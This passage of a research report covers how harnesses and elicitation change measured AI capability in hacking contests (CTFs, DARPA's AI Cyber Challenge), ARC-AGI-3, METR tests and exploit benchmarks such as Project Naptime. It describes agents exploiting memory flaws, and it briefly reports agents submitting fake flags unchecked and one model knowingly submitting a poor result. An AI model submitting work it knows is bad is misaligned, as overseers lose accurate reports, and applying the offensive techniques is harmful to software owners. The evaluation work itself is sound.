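유 also reports that observers took the result as a sign that AI can't yet match human strategy on complex problems. But according to a subheading in the same article, the winning strategy combined several AI models. If so, the agent lost at least partly to people who were using AI themselves, and the contest compares two ways of eliciting AI, one with no human in control and one in which experts choose among models and direct them. A single KAIST entry can't show whether its harness or its model held it back.

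### The loss of a human-only comparison group

AI has become common among the strongest human teams in other contests. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* reports figures from Hack The Box's 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, a contest for company and institutional security teams. Of the top 25 teams, 17 had an account designated for an AI agent, as did 33 of the top 100. In total, 54 teams had 93 such accounts, but only 46 of the accounts were active. They made up 2.7% of registered accounts and submitted 4.2% of the flags.

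These numbers probably understate the use of AI, because a player can run a model privately and submit the flag from a personal account. They also don't show that agents are the reason the top teams ranked so high. Strong teams may have adopted agents sooner, and ITPro's *Top security teams use AI agents, says Hack The Box* (2026) quotes Hack The Box as saying that the findings don't establish a causal effect. The article also presents the 36-to-32 result and the 3.2 ratio as if they came from the same event as the 2026 figures, but both come from NeuroGrid, as Help Net Security reports.

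Fifteen teams completed the 2026 benchmark, up from three in 2025 and two in 2024. AI may have contributed to the increase, but the challenges, the entrants and their tools had all changed. A car-hacking contest at the DEF CON conference in August 2026 is a more direct example of people and AI working together. The security company AUTOCRYPT (2026) announced that its team had beaten a field of 83 by having several AI agents search for weaknesses while its researchers reviewed the findings and chose the next step.

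picoCTF has the longest record of the change. Kearns, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Skill or Shortcut?*, studied six years of data from the contest, which their institute at Carnegie Mellon University runs. In 2025, when Claude solved 32 of 41 challenges, 1,500 points separated the first team from the fiftieth. In 2026 the top 50 all solved everything and tied on score. The median time to the first solve of a hard challenge fell from about 40 minutes to five.

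Kearns and colleagues cannot see which tools the players used, so they infer AI's role by ruling out other causes. Leaked answers would normally produce a late burst of solves among weaker teams, but these solves came immediately and from the top teams. They also judge that the challenges were no easier than before, though this is the organisers' assessment of their own work. Some players gave direct evidence of AI use by complaining that their agents had found fake flags online and submitted them without checking. AI is therefore the most likely explanation, but the data can't separate the effect of newer models from that of players learning to use them better.

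Such changes led to the claim, in kabir.au's *The CTF scene is dead* (2026), that frontier AI has "broken the open CTF format". The essay, published on 1 May, is by a player whose international team had regularly finished in the top ten. It argues from experience and contains no statistics on participation. It dates the break to Claude Opus 4.5, which let agents solve most medium challenges, and to tools that let a team automatically start one agent for every challenge. Players who refused such help were then slower. With GPT-5.5, agents could also solve some of the hardest exercises on Hack The Box, and results came to depend more on who could pay for enough agents.

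Some critics of the essay object that AI still fails at the hardest finals, such as DEF CON's. The author agrees but replies that few people reach those finals, and that the qualifying rounds are easier and so more exposed to agents. Others compare AI to chess engines, which have not killed chess. He answers that chess players may not use engines during a game, whereas nobody can enforce such a rule in an open online CTF. A Hacker News commenter under frays' post *Frontier AI has broken the open CTF format* thought that models still fail on novel and obscure material, such as footnotes in hardware manuals.

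OtterSec agrees with much of the diagnosis but blames the scoring. A Jeopardy challenge is either solved or not, so once AI can solve nearly everything, luck and spending decide the ranking. In June 2026 the firm tried a challenge in which teams reverse-engineered a shooting game and wrote bots to play against one another. Such a contest has no maximum score, which would help to separate good elicitation from better elicitation. But a bot's result depends on its opponents, so scores from different years wouldn't be comparable. OtterSec also suggests supervised events without AI, which could restore a human comparison group on a small scale.

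That group can also affect estimates of an agent's time horizon. Petrov and Volkov's one-hour estimate depended on how long people took to solve each challenge. Suppose an agent solves half of the challenges that take unaided people an hour. If players with AI finish the same challenges in ten minutes, the same calculation gives a horizon of ten minutes, although the agent hasn't changed.

If the essay's complaint is right and scoreboards now reward running agents, an open CTF is already an elicitation contest with far more teams than Palisade attracted. An organiser could learn much more about elicitation from one by asking the leading teams to declare their models, harnesses, spending and human help.

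## DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge: seven teams on the same code

DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, ran the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) from 2023 to 2025. Teams had to build systems that find and repair security flaws in software without human help, and their spending on models and computing was capped. In the hacking contests, teams could spend what they liked, and people could often step in to help an agent. All the AIxCC finalists worked on the same programs. The organisers had planted flaws in them, so they could count what the teams missed as well as what they found.

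### The rules

Forty-two teams entered. After a semifinal in August 2024, DARPA (2024) named seven finalists and awarded each $2 million. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account of the final in *SoK*. Members of the winning team led the group, which includes organisers and members of three finalist teams. They worked from the organisers' database and the code of all seven systems.

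The scored round lasted about 143 hours. Each team could use up to $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of language model credit. The challenges came from 24 open-source projects written in C and Java, such as Wireshark, which analyses network traffic. Some challenges covered a whole program and others only a recent change to one. The rules strictly prohibited human interaction, according to the runner-up, Trail of Bits (2025). Teams could not touch their systems after deploying them, according to *PatchIsland* (2026), a paper on the winner's repair software. *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winner's own report, describes three unscored rounds in which the finalists could practise.

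Each entry was in effect a very large harness that combined language models with conventional tools. The most important tool was the fuzzer, which runs a program on huge numbers of altered inputs to find crashes. Many teams also used static analysers, which scan for suspicious code without running it.

### Scoring and the planted flaws

A system could score in four ways:

- An input that made the program crash or misbehave, called a proof of vulnerability, earned 1 to 2 points.
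- A patch that removed the flaw and left the program working earned 3 to 6 points.
- A correct verdict on whether a warning from a static analyser was real earned 0.5 to 1 point.
- A bundle that correctly linked the submissions about one flaw earned up to 7 points, and a wrong bundle could cost as many.

Except for bundles, submissions earned full points if made immediately and half if made at the last minute. The organisers then reduced a team's total on each challenge according to its share of correct submissions, r. A team with 90% correct lost almost nothing, one with 50% lost 6% of its points, and one with 40% lost 13%. These figures fit a multiplier of 1 − (1 − r)⁴. For example, a system that immediately submitted a crashing input and a correct patch for the same flaw would earn 2 + 6 = 8 points, and would keep 7.5 of them if half of its submissions on that challenge were wrong. With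 the same share of wrong submissions, the same work submitted at the last minute would earn 3.75.

The organisers tested each patch against the crashing inputs from every team, so a patch that blocked only one of several ways to trigger a flaw could fail. They also checked patches by hand after the contest.

The organisers had written most of the planted flaws themselves, modelled on older ones, so that the language models could not have been trained on them. The total number of planted flaws was known, unlike the number of real flaws in most code, although the organisers had to correct it. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) first gave the total as 70 and later as 63. The seven teams together found 54 of the 63 (86%) and patched 43 (68%). The award slides by Carney, in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, still give 77%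 and 61%, based on the old total.

In the semifinal, teams found 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%. The improvement in the final reflects newer models and another year of engineering, but also different rules. For example, a semifinal team could earn points for a patch only if it had also produced an input that crashed the program.

### The results

The counts in the table include real flaws that the teams came across as well as planted ones. They are calculated from the number of submissions and the accuracy that Zhang and colleagues report for each team.

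| Team and system | Score | Flaws found | Flaws patched | Correct patches, % of submitted | Spending on language models | Prize in the final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta (Atlantis) | 392.8 | 43 | 31 | 84 | $29,400 | $4 million |
| Trail of Bits (Buttercup) | 219.4 | 28 | 19 | 79 | $21,100 | $3 million |
| Theori (RoboDuck) | 210.7 | 34 | 20 | 32 | $11,500 | $1.5 million |
| All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain (FuzzingBrain) | 153.7 | 28 | 14 | 23 | $12,200 | None |
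| Shellphish (Artiphishell) | 135.9 | 28 | 11 | 100 | $2,900 | None |
| 42-b3yond-6ug (BugBuster) | 105.0 | 41 | 3 | 75 | $1,100 | None |
| Lacrosse (Lacrosse) | 9.6 | 1 | 1 | 33 | $600 | None |

*All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (Sheng, Woodcock and colleagues, 2025), the fourth-placed team's own paper, gives the same counts: 28 flaws found, six of them previously unknown real ones, and 14 patched.

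The ranking depended heavily on things other than skill at finding flaws. Theori had more points than Trail of Bits before the accuracy penalty but finished 8.7 points behind after it, which cost Theori $1.5 million in prize money. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the differences in score to reliability. Trail of Bits and Theori almost stopped scoring partway through, probably because one Wireshark challenge needed about a terabyte of disk space. Lacrosse's main server ran out of memory and never recovered. 42-b3yond-6ug found 41 flaws but was credited with only three patches, because a bug in its submission software lost it most of its patch points. Even the winner failed on every challenge from one Java project, Apache POI, without any warning.

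DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per successful task, which looks too low if each success counts once. Carney gives total spending of $359,000, and the teams made roughly 430 correct submissions, excluding duplicates, which comes to more than $800 each. DARPA may have counted duplicates. Neither average includes the cost of two years of development.

### RoboDuck and BugBuster

Just before the results, Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025) described finalists who disagreed about whether AI should replace traditional tools or supplement them. Theori and 42-b3yond-6ug held very different views on this question.

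Theori built RoboDuck around language-model agents. Models and a static analyser picked out suspicious places in the code, and RoboDuck ranked them by a model's confidence in its answer. One agent then tried to find an input that would make the program reach the suspicious line, and another tried to modify that input to cause a crash. RoboDuck also ran ordinary fuzzing alongside the agents.

BugBuster relied on fuzzing and program analysis to find flaws. It identified the parts of a program that could lead to a dangerous operation and concentrated the fuzzer on those. It used language models only for supporting tasks in the search, such as writing the first inputs for the fuzzer to alter. For patching, though, BugBuster too depended on a language-model agent, which it ran in 16 variants.

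Models accounted for 36% of RoboDuck's spending on models and cloud computing, and for only 3% of BugBuster's. BugBuster still found more flaws, 41 to RoboDuck's 34. It earned 49.1 points for inputs that crashed C code, to RoboDuck's 22.7, but RoboDuck earned more for Java, with 31.6 points to BugBuster's 21.1.

A laboratory test by Zhang and colleagues helps to explain the difference. They ran plain fuzzing on the planted flaws without the pressures of the contest, and it found 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java. The Java programs often require input in a strict format, which random changes tend to break, whereas a language model can work out the format from the source code. RoboDuck's breakdown probably also contributed to its deficit in C, because many of the flaws that suited fuzzers came up in the later phases, when RoboDuck had almost stopped scoring.

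Team Atlanta used both approaches. It added any technique that found something the others missed, and it spent more than any other team on both models and computing.

### Common tasks, different models

The final standardized tasks and spending limits much better than the hacking contests did, but each team chose its own models, so the scores can't separate the effect of a good harness from that of a good choice of models. Carney lists o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini as Theori's three most-used models, while Lacrosse relied mainly on GPT-4.1 and two smaller models. Team Atlanta's top three all came from OpenAI, yet two thirds of its model spending went to Anthropic, so the lists presumably rank models by number of calls, not by spending. Trail of Bits deliberately avoided expensive reasoning models and still came second, which suggests that careful division of the work can make up for a weaker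 model, though its rivals' penalties and breakdowns also helped.

No team used its full budget. Higher-ranked teams spent more on models, with only Theori and All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain out of order. Using models more may bring out more ability, but the pattern could also arise because a system that has crashed stops buying model time.

The scoring suited a contest about defence. A patch was worth three times as much as a crashing input, and wrong submissions were penalised, so teams had reason to hold back doubtful findings and put effort into repairs. An attacker needs no patches, can tolerate many false alarms, and would restart a crashed server, which the rules forbade. The results therefore underestimate how well AI can find flaws. Patching was also less successful in the contest than in earlier testing. *PatchIsland* repaired 84 of 92 flaws in its developers' own tests, but 31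 of 43 in the final.

Together, the seven AIxCC teams found 54 planted flaws, many more than the best team alone. Team Atlanta found at most 43, so the other six teams contributed at least 11. Different ideas explain only part of this gain. On Apache POI, which contained seven planted flaws, the other teams may have done better simply because their software worked. In the hacking contests, by contrast, pooling the agents' solutions probably added little.

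Even seven teams together can miss flaws that simple tools find. In the laboratory, plain fuzzing found 34 of the 63 planted flaws. The finalists together found 54, including 22 of the 29 that fuzzing missed, so they must have missed two that fuzzing found. Two simple patching agents also patched, between them, nine flaws that no finalist patched. The patching comparison is less fair, because the agents were given the crashing input and the finalists had to find it first.

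Some misses came from assumptions that several systems shared. One flaw caused a crash only on the second run, so systems that checked an input only once discarded the correct answer. METR would class this as a spurious failure.

### Re-runs with newer models

The rules required the finalists to release their systems, and AI Cyber Challenge's *Open Source Archive* links to all seven. A researcher could in principle run one system on the 63 planted flaws with its 2025 models and then with newer ones, changing only the models.

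Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) comes close to this experiment, but it covers only patching and uses general coding agents instead of the released systems. Zhang and colleagues had already given the 63 crashes to Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model the finalists could have used. Claude Code repaired 33 of them. In February 2026 Team Atlanta tested ten combinations of four agents and five newer models. The weakest combination repaired about 36 of the crashes and the best about 45.

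The agents had changed along with the models, so the improvement can't be credited to the models alone. But the 2025 figure pools three runs, while each 2026 combination had only one, which understates the newer results. GitHub's coding agent, Copilot, allows a cleaner comparison because it can run models from several companies. Team Atlanta found that switching models usually made more difference than switching agents, which changed the result by only a few patches. Copilot did better with Claude Opus 4.6 than Anthropic's own agent did.

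Xu, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching*, conclude nearly the opposite, that a system's design and the number of rounds it gets matter more than the model alone. They rebuilt three kinds of patching system used by the finalists, from a fixed sequence of steps to a group of cooperating agents, and tested them on 19 Java flaws from AIxCC. The best of the three repaired 13, while Claude Code repaired 16. *Prism* (2026) also points to the importance of design. This newer patching system repaired 77 of 92 AIxCC flaws and beat the alternatives its developers tried by 27 to 70 percentage points.

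The two conclusions are compatible. Team Atlanta compared four general coding agents that work in much the same way, so the harness could make little difference, while Xu and colleagues compared very different designs. Their result is also less certain than it looks, because a lead of three on 19 flaws is small and they counted a patch as correct if it stopped the crash and passed the project's tests. When Zhang and colleagues manually reviewed patches that had passed such checks, they rejected 38% of Claude Code's. Most of the rejected patches hid the symptom, fixed only part of the flaw or changed what the program did.

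The released systems are difficult to run. Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *OSS-CRS* that all of them were built for the contest's cloud set-up, which no longer exists, and that Atlantis needed more than 20 virtual machines. They adapted three of Atlantis's flaw-finding components to run on a single computer and tried them on eight other open-source projects, with a limit of $50 for language models per run. The components found ten unknown flaws, three of them severe. This confirms that the software works outside the contest, but the test used different targets and models such as GPT-4o, so it cannot show what a newer model would add. Their framework lets users switch models by editing a configuration file, and they are developing a benchmark for comparing whole systems under controlled conditions.

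## ARC-AGI: the same model scored under different harnesses

ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests for AI, allows a cleaner comparison of harnesses than DARPA's contest, where each team chose its own models. In September 2026 ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the series, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same hidden games in two harnesses. Its report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gives a best score of 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in the other.

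### The puzzles

Each task in the first two versions of ARC-AGI shows a few pairs of coloured grids. An unstated rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and the solver gets two guesses at applying the rule to a new grid. If every example shows a hollow shape and then the same shape filled with red, the solver should fill the new shape with red. Most tasks are harder. People take about 30 seconds on a task from the first version, released in 2019, and about five minutes on one from ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025.

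ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with small turn-based games in March 2026. The ARC Prize Foundation's paper on it, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), explains that the player gets no instructions and has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning, then complete a series of levels.

The score depends on the number of actions. If people typically complete a level in h actions and the AI takes a, the level earns

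score = (h/a)²

with a small bonus for beating the human figure. An AI that needs 100 actions where people need 10 gets 1%. Later levels count for more, and ARC Prize stops a run that reaches five times the human count. A total of 62.7% therefore doesn't mean that the AI won 62.7% of the games. An agent that finished every level with 26% more actions than people would score about the same.

### Hidden tasks and outside entries

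Each version has a public set of tasks and two hidden ones. ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, 55 "semi-private" ones for ranking commercial models and 55 private ones for a prize contest. The semi-private games pass through the AI companies' servers, so ARC Prize requires the companies not to retain them, and it accepts that some may leak over time. A score on the public games is much weaker evidence than a score on the hidden ones. To show this, ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

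An outside team can post its own result on a Community Leaderboard, which ARC Prize doesn't normally verify. ARC Prize picks a few exceptional open-source entries to test itself. Its staff audit the code, open the team's notebook, swap in the semi-private tasks and run it with their own accounts. The run has to finish within 12 hours and cost no more than $10,000. ARC Prize accepts the result if it is within 3 percentage points of the team's public score on ARC-AGI-2, or within 15 on ARC-AGI-3. Because ARC Prize uses a single run, a difference of a point or two between entries may be chance.

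### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. The model sees the game, replies with an action and can carry written notes forward to later turns. The Provider Adapter harness uses the features a company designed to manage its model's context. Astra has two such features. One preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests, and the other, called compaction, condenses a long conversation so that the model can keep using its earlier work.

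OpenAI had already explained in July why these features might matter, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had an official score of 7.8%. OpenAI examined the model's attempts and found that the official harness discarded its private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again on each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. With both features switched on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

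ARC Prize tested Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it answers.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard (to nearest $1,000) | Cost, Adapter (to nearest $1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
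| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The two headline scores come from different effort levels. At maximum effort in both harnesses the gap is 36 points, and at low effort it is 80. The adapter was also cheaper at every level, so the higher scores didn't come from a larger budget. (All 12 runs cost more than the $10,000 that ARC Prize's testing policy allows.)

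The Standard harness seems to have stopped Astra from finishing many games, as well as slowing it down. Testing 80 public and semi-private games at six effort levels gives 480 combinations of game and effort level, but ARC Prize counts only 167 that Astra solved in both harnesses. Because the adapter's scores were so close to 100%, most of the other 313 were probably failures in the Standard harness.

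It's less clear which of the two features helped more, because the published scores are for both together. If "none" in the bottom row of the table means that Astra did no hidden reasoning, the first feature had nothing to preserve, and the rise from 35.2% to 96.7% must have come from compaction or some other difference between the harnesses.

ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the like-for-like figure because models from every company face the same interface. It also believes that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI), able to learn any skill as efficiently as a person, should be able to solve the games under those conditions. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, used 99.9%. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including its own, then compared 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison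 is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement that the new harness can't explain.

### Whether the harness counts as part of the capability

OpenAI argues that the score should count because its models are trained to keep their reasoning and run that way in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming agent. A test that discards the reasoning measures the model in a condition few customers would choose. The adapter also contains no knowledge of the games, and most of what it preserves is the model's own work, so it's hard to argue that the harness solved the puzzles.

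The Next Web objects that an assembled system scored 99.9%, while OpenAI sells a model. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* adds that rival developers have no access to the adapter, though The Next Web also notes that the adapter uses documented features any developer can call. Both can be true, because anyone can use those features with OpenAI's models, but rivals can't use them to run their own models. These are fair objections to ranking companies by the score, but they do little to weaken the claim that Astra can finish the games. A safety tester needs to know what a customer could get the model to do, and 99.9% is the better estimate of that.

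A score is harder to credit to the model when the harness includes strategies or tools for the task. Before the launch of ARC-AGI-3, researchers built harnesses after studying three of its public games. One of these harnesses, from Duke University, raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and left it at 0.0% on another. The Foundation concluded that such harnesses don't carry over to unfamiliar games and partly measure the skill of the people who wrote them. But the result also shows that Opus 4.6 could play the first game nearly perfectly with the right help, which a tester who saw only the 0.0% would not have guessed.

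François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, judges a harness by whether it was made for the benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that after OpenAI published its results for Sol, he ruled out harnesses that contain knowledge of the test but accepted general settings "that are available to all API users". He conceded that different settings for different companies create a "potential parity issue", but thought it tolerable if testers report the settings and the cost. This was a change from the Foundation's paper, which had said that official scores would use no harness. ARC Prize now publishes both results with labels.

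Even the Standard harness doesn't isolate the model. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper acknowledges that a company's model could use its own tools behind the API, where ARC Prize can't see them. It also says the best ideas from outside harnesses will probably become part of the models. Step-by-step reasoning, for example, began as a way of prompting GPT-3 and was later built into OpenAI's o1, so the boundary between harness and model may keep shifting.

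Other companies' results with Claude Opus 5 need more caution than the Astra figures. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a verified score of 30.16%. NVIDIA reports 100% for the same model in its own agent system, and Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports 99.95% with a harness that lets the model write and run code. Strands Agents played 25 games, the same number as in the public set, while the 30.16% comes from the semi-private set, so the 70-point difference combines the effect of the harness with a change of tasks. It isn't clear which set is harder, because the paper calls the public games easier and ARC Prize's current policy calls them harder. Strands Agents published its code, so others could repeat the test.

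### An outside team on ARC-AGI-2

One person built the best-documented outside entry on the older grid puzzles. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes the solver, which ARC Prize verified at 72.9% in February 2026, then the highest score on its leaderboard. The solver collects up to 29 answers to each puzzle from GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. Some answers come from a text version of the grids, some from a picture, and some from a program the model writes. Three more copies of GPT-5.2 then read all the answers with their reasoning and pick the two best.

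| System on ARC-AGI-2, February 2026 | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Land's solver | 72.9% | $38.99 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, run plainly | 54.2% | $15.72 |
| Gemini 3 Pro in a harness by the company Poetiq | 54.0% | $30.57 |
| GPT-5.2 at highest effort, run plainly | 52.9% | $1.90 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, run plainly | 37.6% | $2.40 |

Land's abstract describes the 54.0% as a result for Gemini 3 Pro alone, but his table credits it to Poetiq's harness. The fairest baseline for Land's own harness is GPT-5.2, the strongest of its component models listed in the table without a harness. Land's harness scored 20 points higher than GPT-5.2 at about 20 times the cost. Switching to the larger GPT-5.2 Pro instead would have added 1.3 points at eight times the cost, so the harness gained much more for the money.

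The official test probably understated the solver's performance a little. To keep the puzzles secret, ARC Prize used a mode of OpenAI's service that retains no data. That mode disabled tool calls, so GPT-5.2 couldn't run its programs and correct them. Unreliable connections also raised the cost. In Land's own run on the public tasks, with tools, the solver scored 76.1% at $19.69 per task. He had tuned it on those tasks, which may also explain some of the difference.

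Most of the gain seems to come from generating many answers per grid. On the public tasks, the final system solved 128 of 167 test grids. By Land's figures, picking the most common answers would have solved about 120, and the judges added the rest. At least one of the 29 answers was correct for 144 grids, so better selection alone could have raised the score further. Land also found that detailed instructions on how to reason made the answers more alike and the results worse.

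The models came from three companies but sometimes made the same mistakes. In one puzzle, a key matched symbols to colours, and the test grid required reversing it. Every model applied the key as before. The solver treated their agreement as a sign that the puzzle was easy, stopped after eight answers and got it wrong. Such an error is hard to notice because the agreed answer was correct in 36 of the 37 cases where the solver stopped early.

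The advantage over plain models didn't last. Land predicted that newer models would narrow the gap, and in July 2026 Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 without a special harness.

### METR's comparison with commercial coding agents

METR found almost no effect from the harness in its own comparison. Critics had suspected that its time horizons, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, were too low because it used simple harnesses instead of the coding agents AI companies sell. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested this with two models. Claude Opus 4.5 ran in ReAct, a plain loop of acting and seeing the result, and in Anthropic's Claude Code. GPT-5 ran in Triframe, which has copies of the model propose and rate several actions before each step, and in OpenAI's Codex.

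METR resampled the results many times and compared the time horizons in each sample. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, practically a tie. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which somewhat favors METR's own harness, but neither difference is statistically significant.

To check whether the commercial agents had run out of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), METR raised Claude Code's allowance fourfold, to 32 million, and its preliminary time horizon barely changed. METR thinks it plausible that GPT-5-Codex, a version of the model made for Codex, would have done better in Codex, but doubts that it would more than double the time horizon. METR also considers its adaptations of the two agents a little rough, and thinks that small changes, such as telling the model not to give up early, could help moderately.

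METR's explanation is that companies design these products for work with a person who checks in often, while its tests have no user. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering to do more. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once followed a four-step plan to the end, saw that the result was poor and submitted it anyway.

### When the choice of harness matters

The two sets of results are compatible if a harness matters most when it removes an obstacle. On ARC-AGI-3, the Standard harness left Sol and Astra without their earlier reasoning in games that depend on remembering what they have learned. METR's simple harnesses already let the agent act, see the result and continue. Claude Code and Codex added longer instructions and to-do lists, which Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 apparently didn't need. Extra components can even lower scores. ARC Prize reports that one of the winning notebooks in the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 prize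 contest scored best with all of its additional components switched off.

Land's solver raised its score in a different way, by generating many attempts and choosing among them. This works when the model sometimes finds the right answer and something can recognise it. On 23 grids every answer in his pool was wrong, so choosing among them could not help, though the judges once combined several faulty solutions into a correct one.

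METR tested only two pairs of harnesses, on mostly software tasks, so its result can't rule out a large effect elsewhere. Reading failed runs, as METR's guidelines recommend, can show whether the harness is at fault in a particular case. OpenAI found the problem with Sol this way.

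## Developers' hacking scores re-tested by outsiders

Outsiders seldom re-test published hacking scores as carefully as ARC Prize re-tested GPT-6 Astra. The best examples are from 2024, when security researchers at Google and at Palisade each took a benchmark on which models had done badly, built a better harness and got much higher scores. Both teams also ran their models in the original set-up, so readers can estimate how much of the gain came from elicitation. Later comparisons, of GPT-5 in 2025 and of Claude in 2026, are harder to interpret because the model changed too.

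### Meta's memory tests and Project Naptime

*CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024) describes a set of security tests for language models that Meta published in April 2024. One group of tests involves buffer overflows, in which a program copies its input into a fixed stretch of memory without checking the length, and the surplus overwrites whatever is stored next to it. One sample program has two such stretches, of 52 and 40 characters, followed by a number. The model has to work out that the first 92 characters fill both stretches and the next few change the number, then choose those few so that the number falls between 8316 and 8337. Changing the number to any other value earns half marks. In a second group, called advanced memory corruption, the model has to supply an input that crashes a faulty program.

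Models did badly on both tests, and Bhatt and colleagues concluded that the models in their current state were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack or defence. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero, thought that Meta had made the tests unrealistically hard. The model received the source code and had to reply with only the answer, without writing out its reasoning, running the program or correcting an answer that was nearly right.

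Glazunov and Brand's system, Project Naptime, gave the model a tool for browsing the code, a Python interpreter, a debugger for inspecting the running program, and a way to submit an answer for automatic checking. The model got up to 20 separate attempts of up to 16 steps each. They ran GPT-4 Turbo, which Meta had also tested, both with Meta's prompt and in Naptime.

| GPT-4 Turbo's average score | Buffer overflow | Memory corruption | Memory corruption, repaired tasks |
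|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's published result | 5% | 16% | Not tested |
| Meta's prompt, re-run once | 2% | 16% | 12% |
| Meta's prompt with crash detector, 1 attempt | Not tested | 32% | 26% |
| Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | 20% | 42% | 32% |
| Naptime, 1 attempt | 71% | 36% | 32% |
| Naptime, 20 attempts | 100% | 76% | 55% |

On buffer overflows, tools and room to reason raised the score from 2% to 71% in a single attempt, and further attempts raised it to 100%. Repetition alone did little, since 20 attempts with Meta's prompt reached only 20%, all of it from half marks.

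On the memory-corruption tests, by contrast, Glazunov and Brand doubled the score to 32% by adding a crash detector alone, which catches memory errors more consistently. (All the later memory-corruption figures in the table include it.) Naptime raised the score to only 36% in a single attempt, but to 76% with repeated attempts. An unexpected character was enough to crash some of the programs, which created an unintended shortcut. After Glazunov and Brand removed the shortcut, Naptime's best score with GPT-4 Turbo fell from 76% to 55%.

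Of the two gains usually credited to Naptime, from 5% to 100% and from 24% to 76%, only the first therefore compares scores from the same model. The 24% is higher than Meta's published score for either of the GPT models that Naptime re-tested, so it presumably belongs to another model. GPT-4 Turbo's score on the second test rose from 16% to 76%. The fairest estimate of what the harness added uses the repaired tasks, the crash detector and 20 attempts on both sides. In that comparison, the score rose from 32% to 55% on the second test and from 20% to 100% on buffer overflows.

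The harness helped some models much more than others. With 20 attempts at the buffer overflows, Gemini 1.5 Pro's score rose from 2% to 99%, but GPT-3.5 Turbo's rose only from 19% to 21%. Glazunov and Brand suggest that smaller models struggle to use several tools in sequence. They also found that Meta's prompt had never mentioned that the task was to exploit a flaw. They had carried this omission into Naptime's prompt and noticed it only by reading the model's attempts. Adding one sentence raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's score from 26% to as much as 72%.

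Despite the higher scores, Glazunov and Brand still thought that such tools needed substantial progress before they could help much in a security researcher's daily work. But Willison (2024) reported in *From Naptime to Big Sleep* that by November 2024, Project Zero had used Naptime's successor to find an unknown flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, before the faulty version was released. The successor was based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, one of the models in the June tests.

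### InterCode-CTF and five weeks of elicitation

InterCode-CTF is a set of 100 challenges from picoCTF, at roughly high-school level. *InterCode* (2023) argued that such challenges need trial and error, because people and agents can rarely solve one in a single attempt. But its default harness left little room for this, since the model could issue only ten commands, saw only the last five with their results, and got at most 500 characters of each result.

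GPT-4o scored 92% in Palisade's re-test. Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024), who carried out the re-test, report in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* that the same model solved only 26 of 85 tasks, or 30%, in the original harness. Petrov and Volkov understate this gain when they describe a rise from up to 40% to 92% with GPT-4o after five weeks of elicitation, because the 40% came from the older GPT-4.

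Palisade's re-run used 85 of the original 100 tasks because the other 15 had become unsolvable or needed a model that can read images. GPT-4 solved 40 tasks in both tests, but its score was 40% in the original and 47% in the re-run because the re-run had fewer tasks.

Turtayev and colleagues began by allowing ten attempts at each task, which raised GPT-4o from 26 solved tasks to 43. They then changed the harness in several ways:

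- They showed the model its full history and up to 3,500 characters of each result.
- They made it give commands and answers in a fixed format that software could read reliably.
- They ran it in Kali Linux and installed programs it had tried to use.
- They switched to the ReAct loop, with a short written thought before each command.
- They added a planning step partway through and raised the limit to 30 turns.

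ReAct with ten turns solved 83% of the tasks. The final agent, which had five attempts per task and used o1-preview, a stronger model, to write the plan, solved 81 of the 85, or 95%. When GPT-4o wrote the plan as well, the agent solved 79, which Petrov and Volkov cite as 92%.

To find out which changes mattered, Turtayev and colleagues altered the final agent in one respect at a time.

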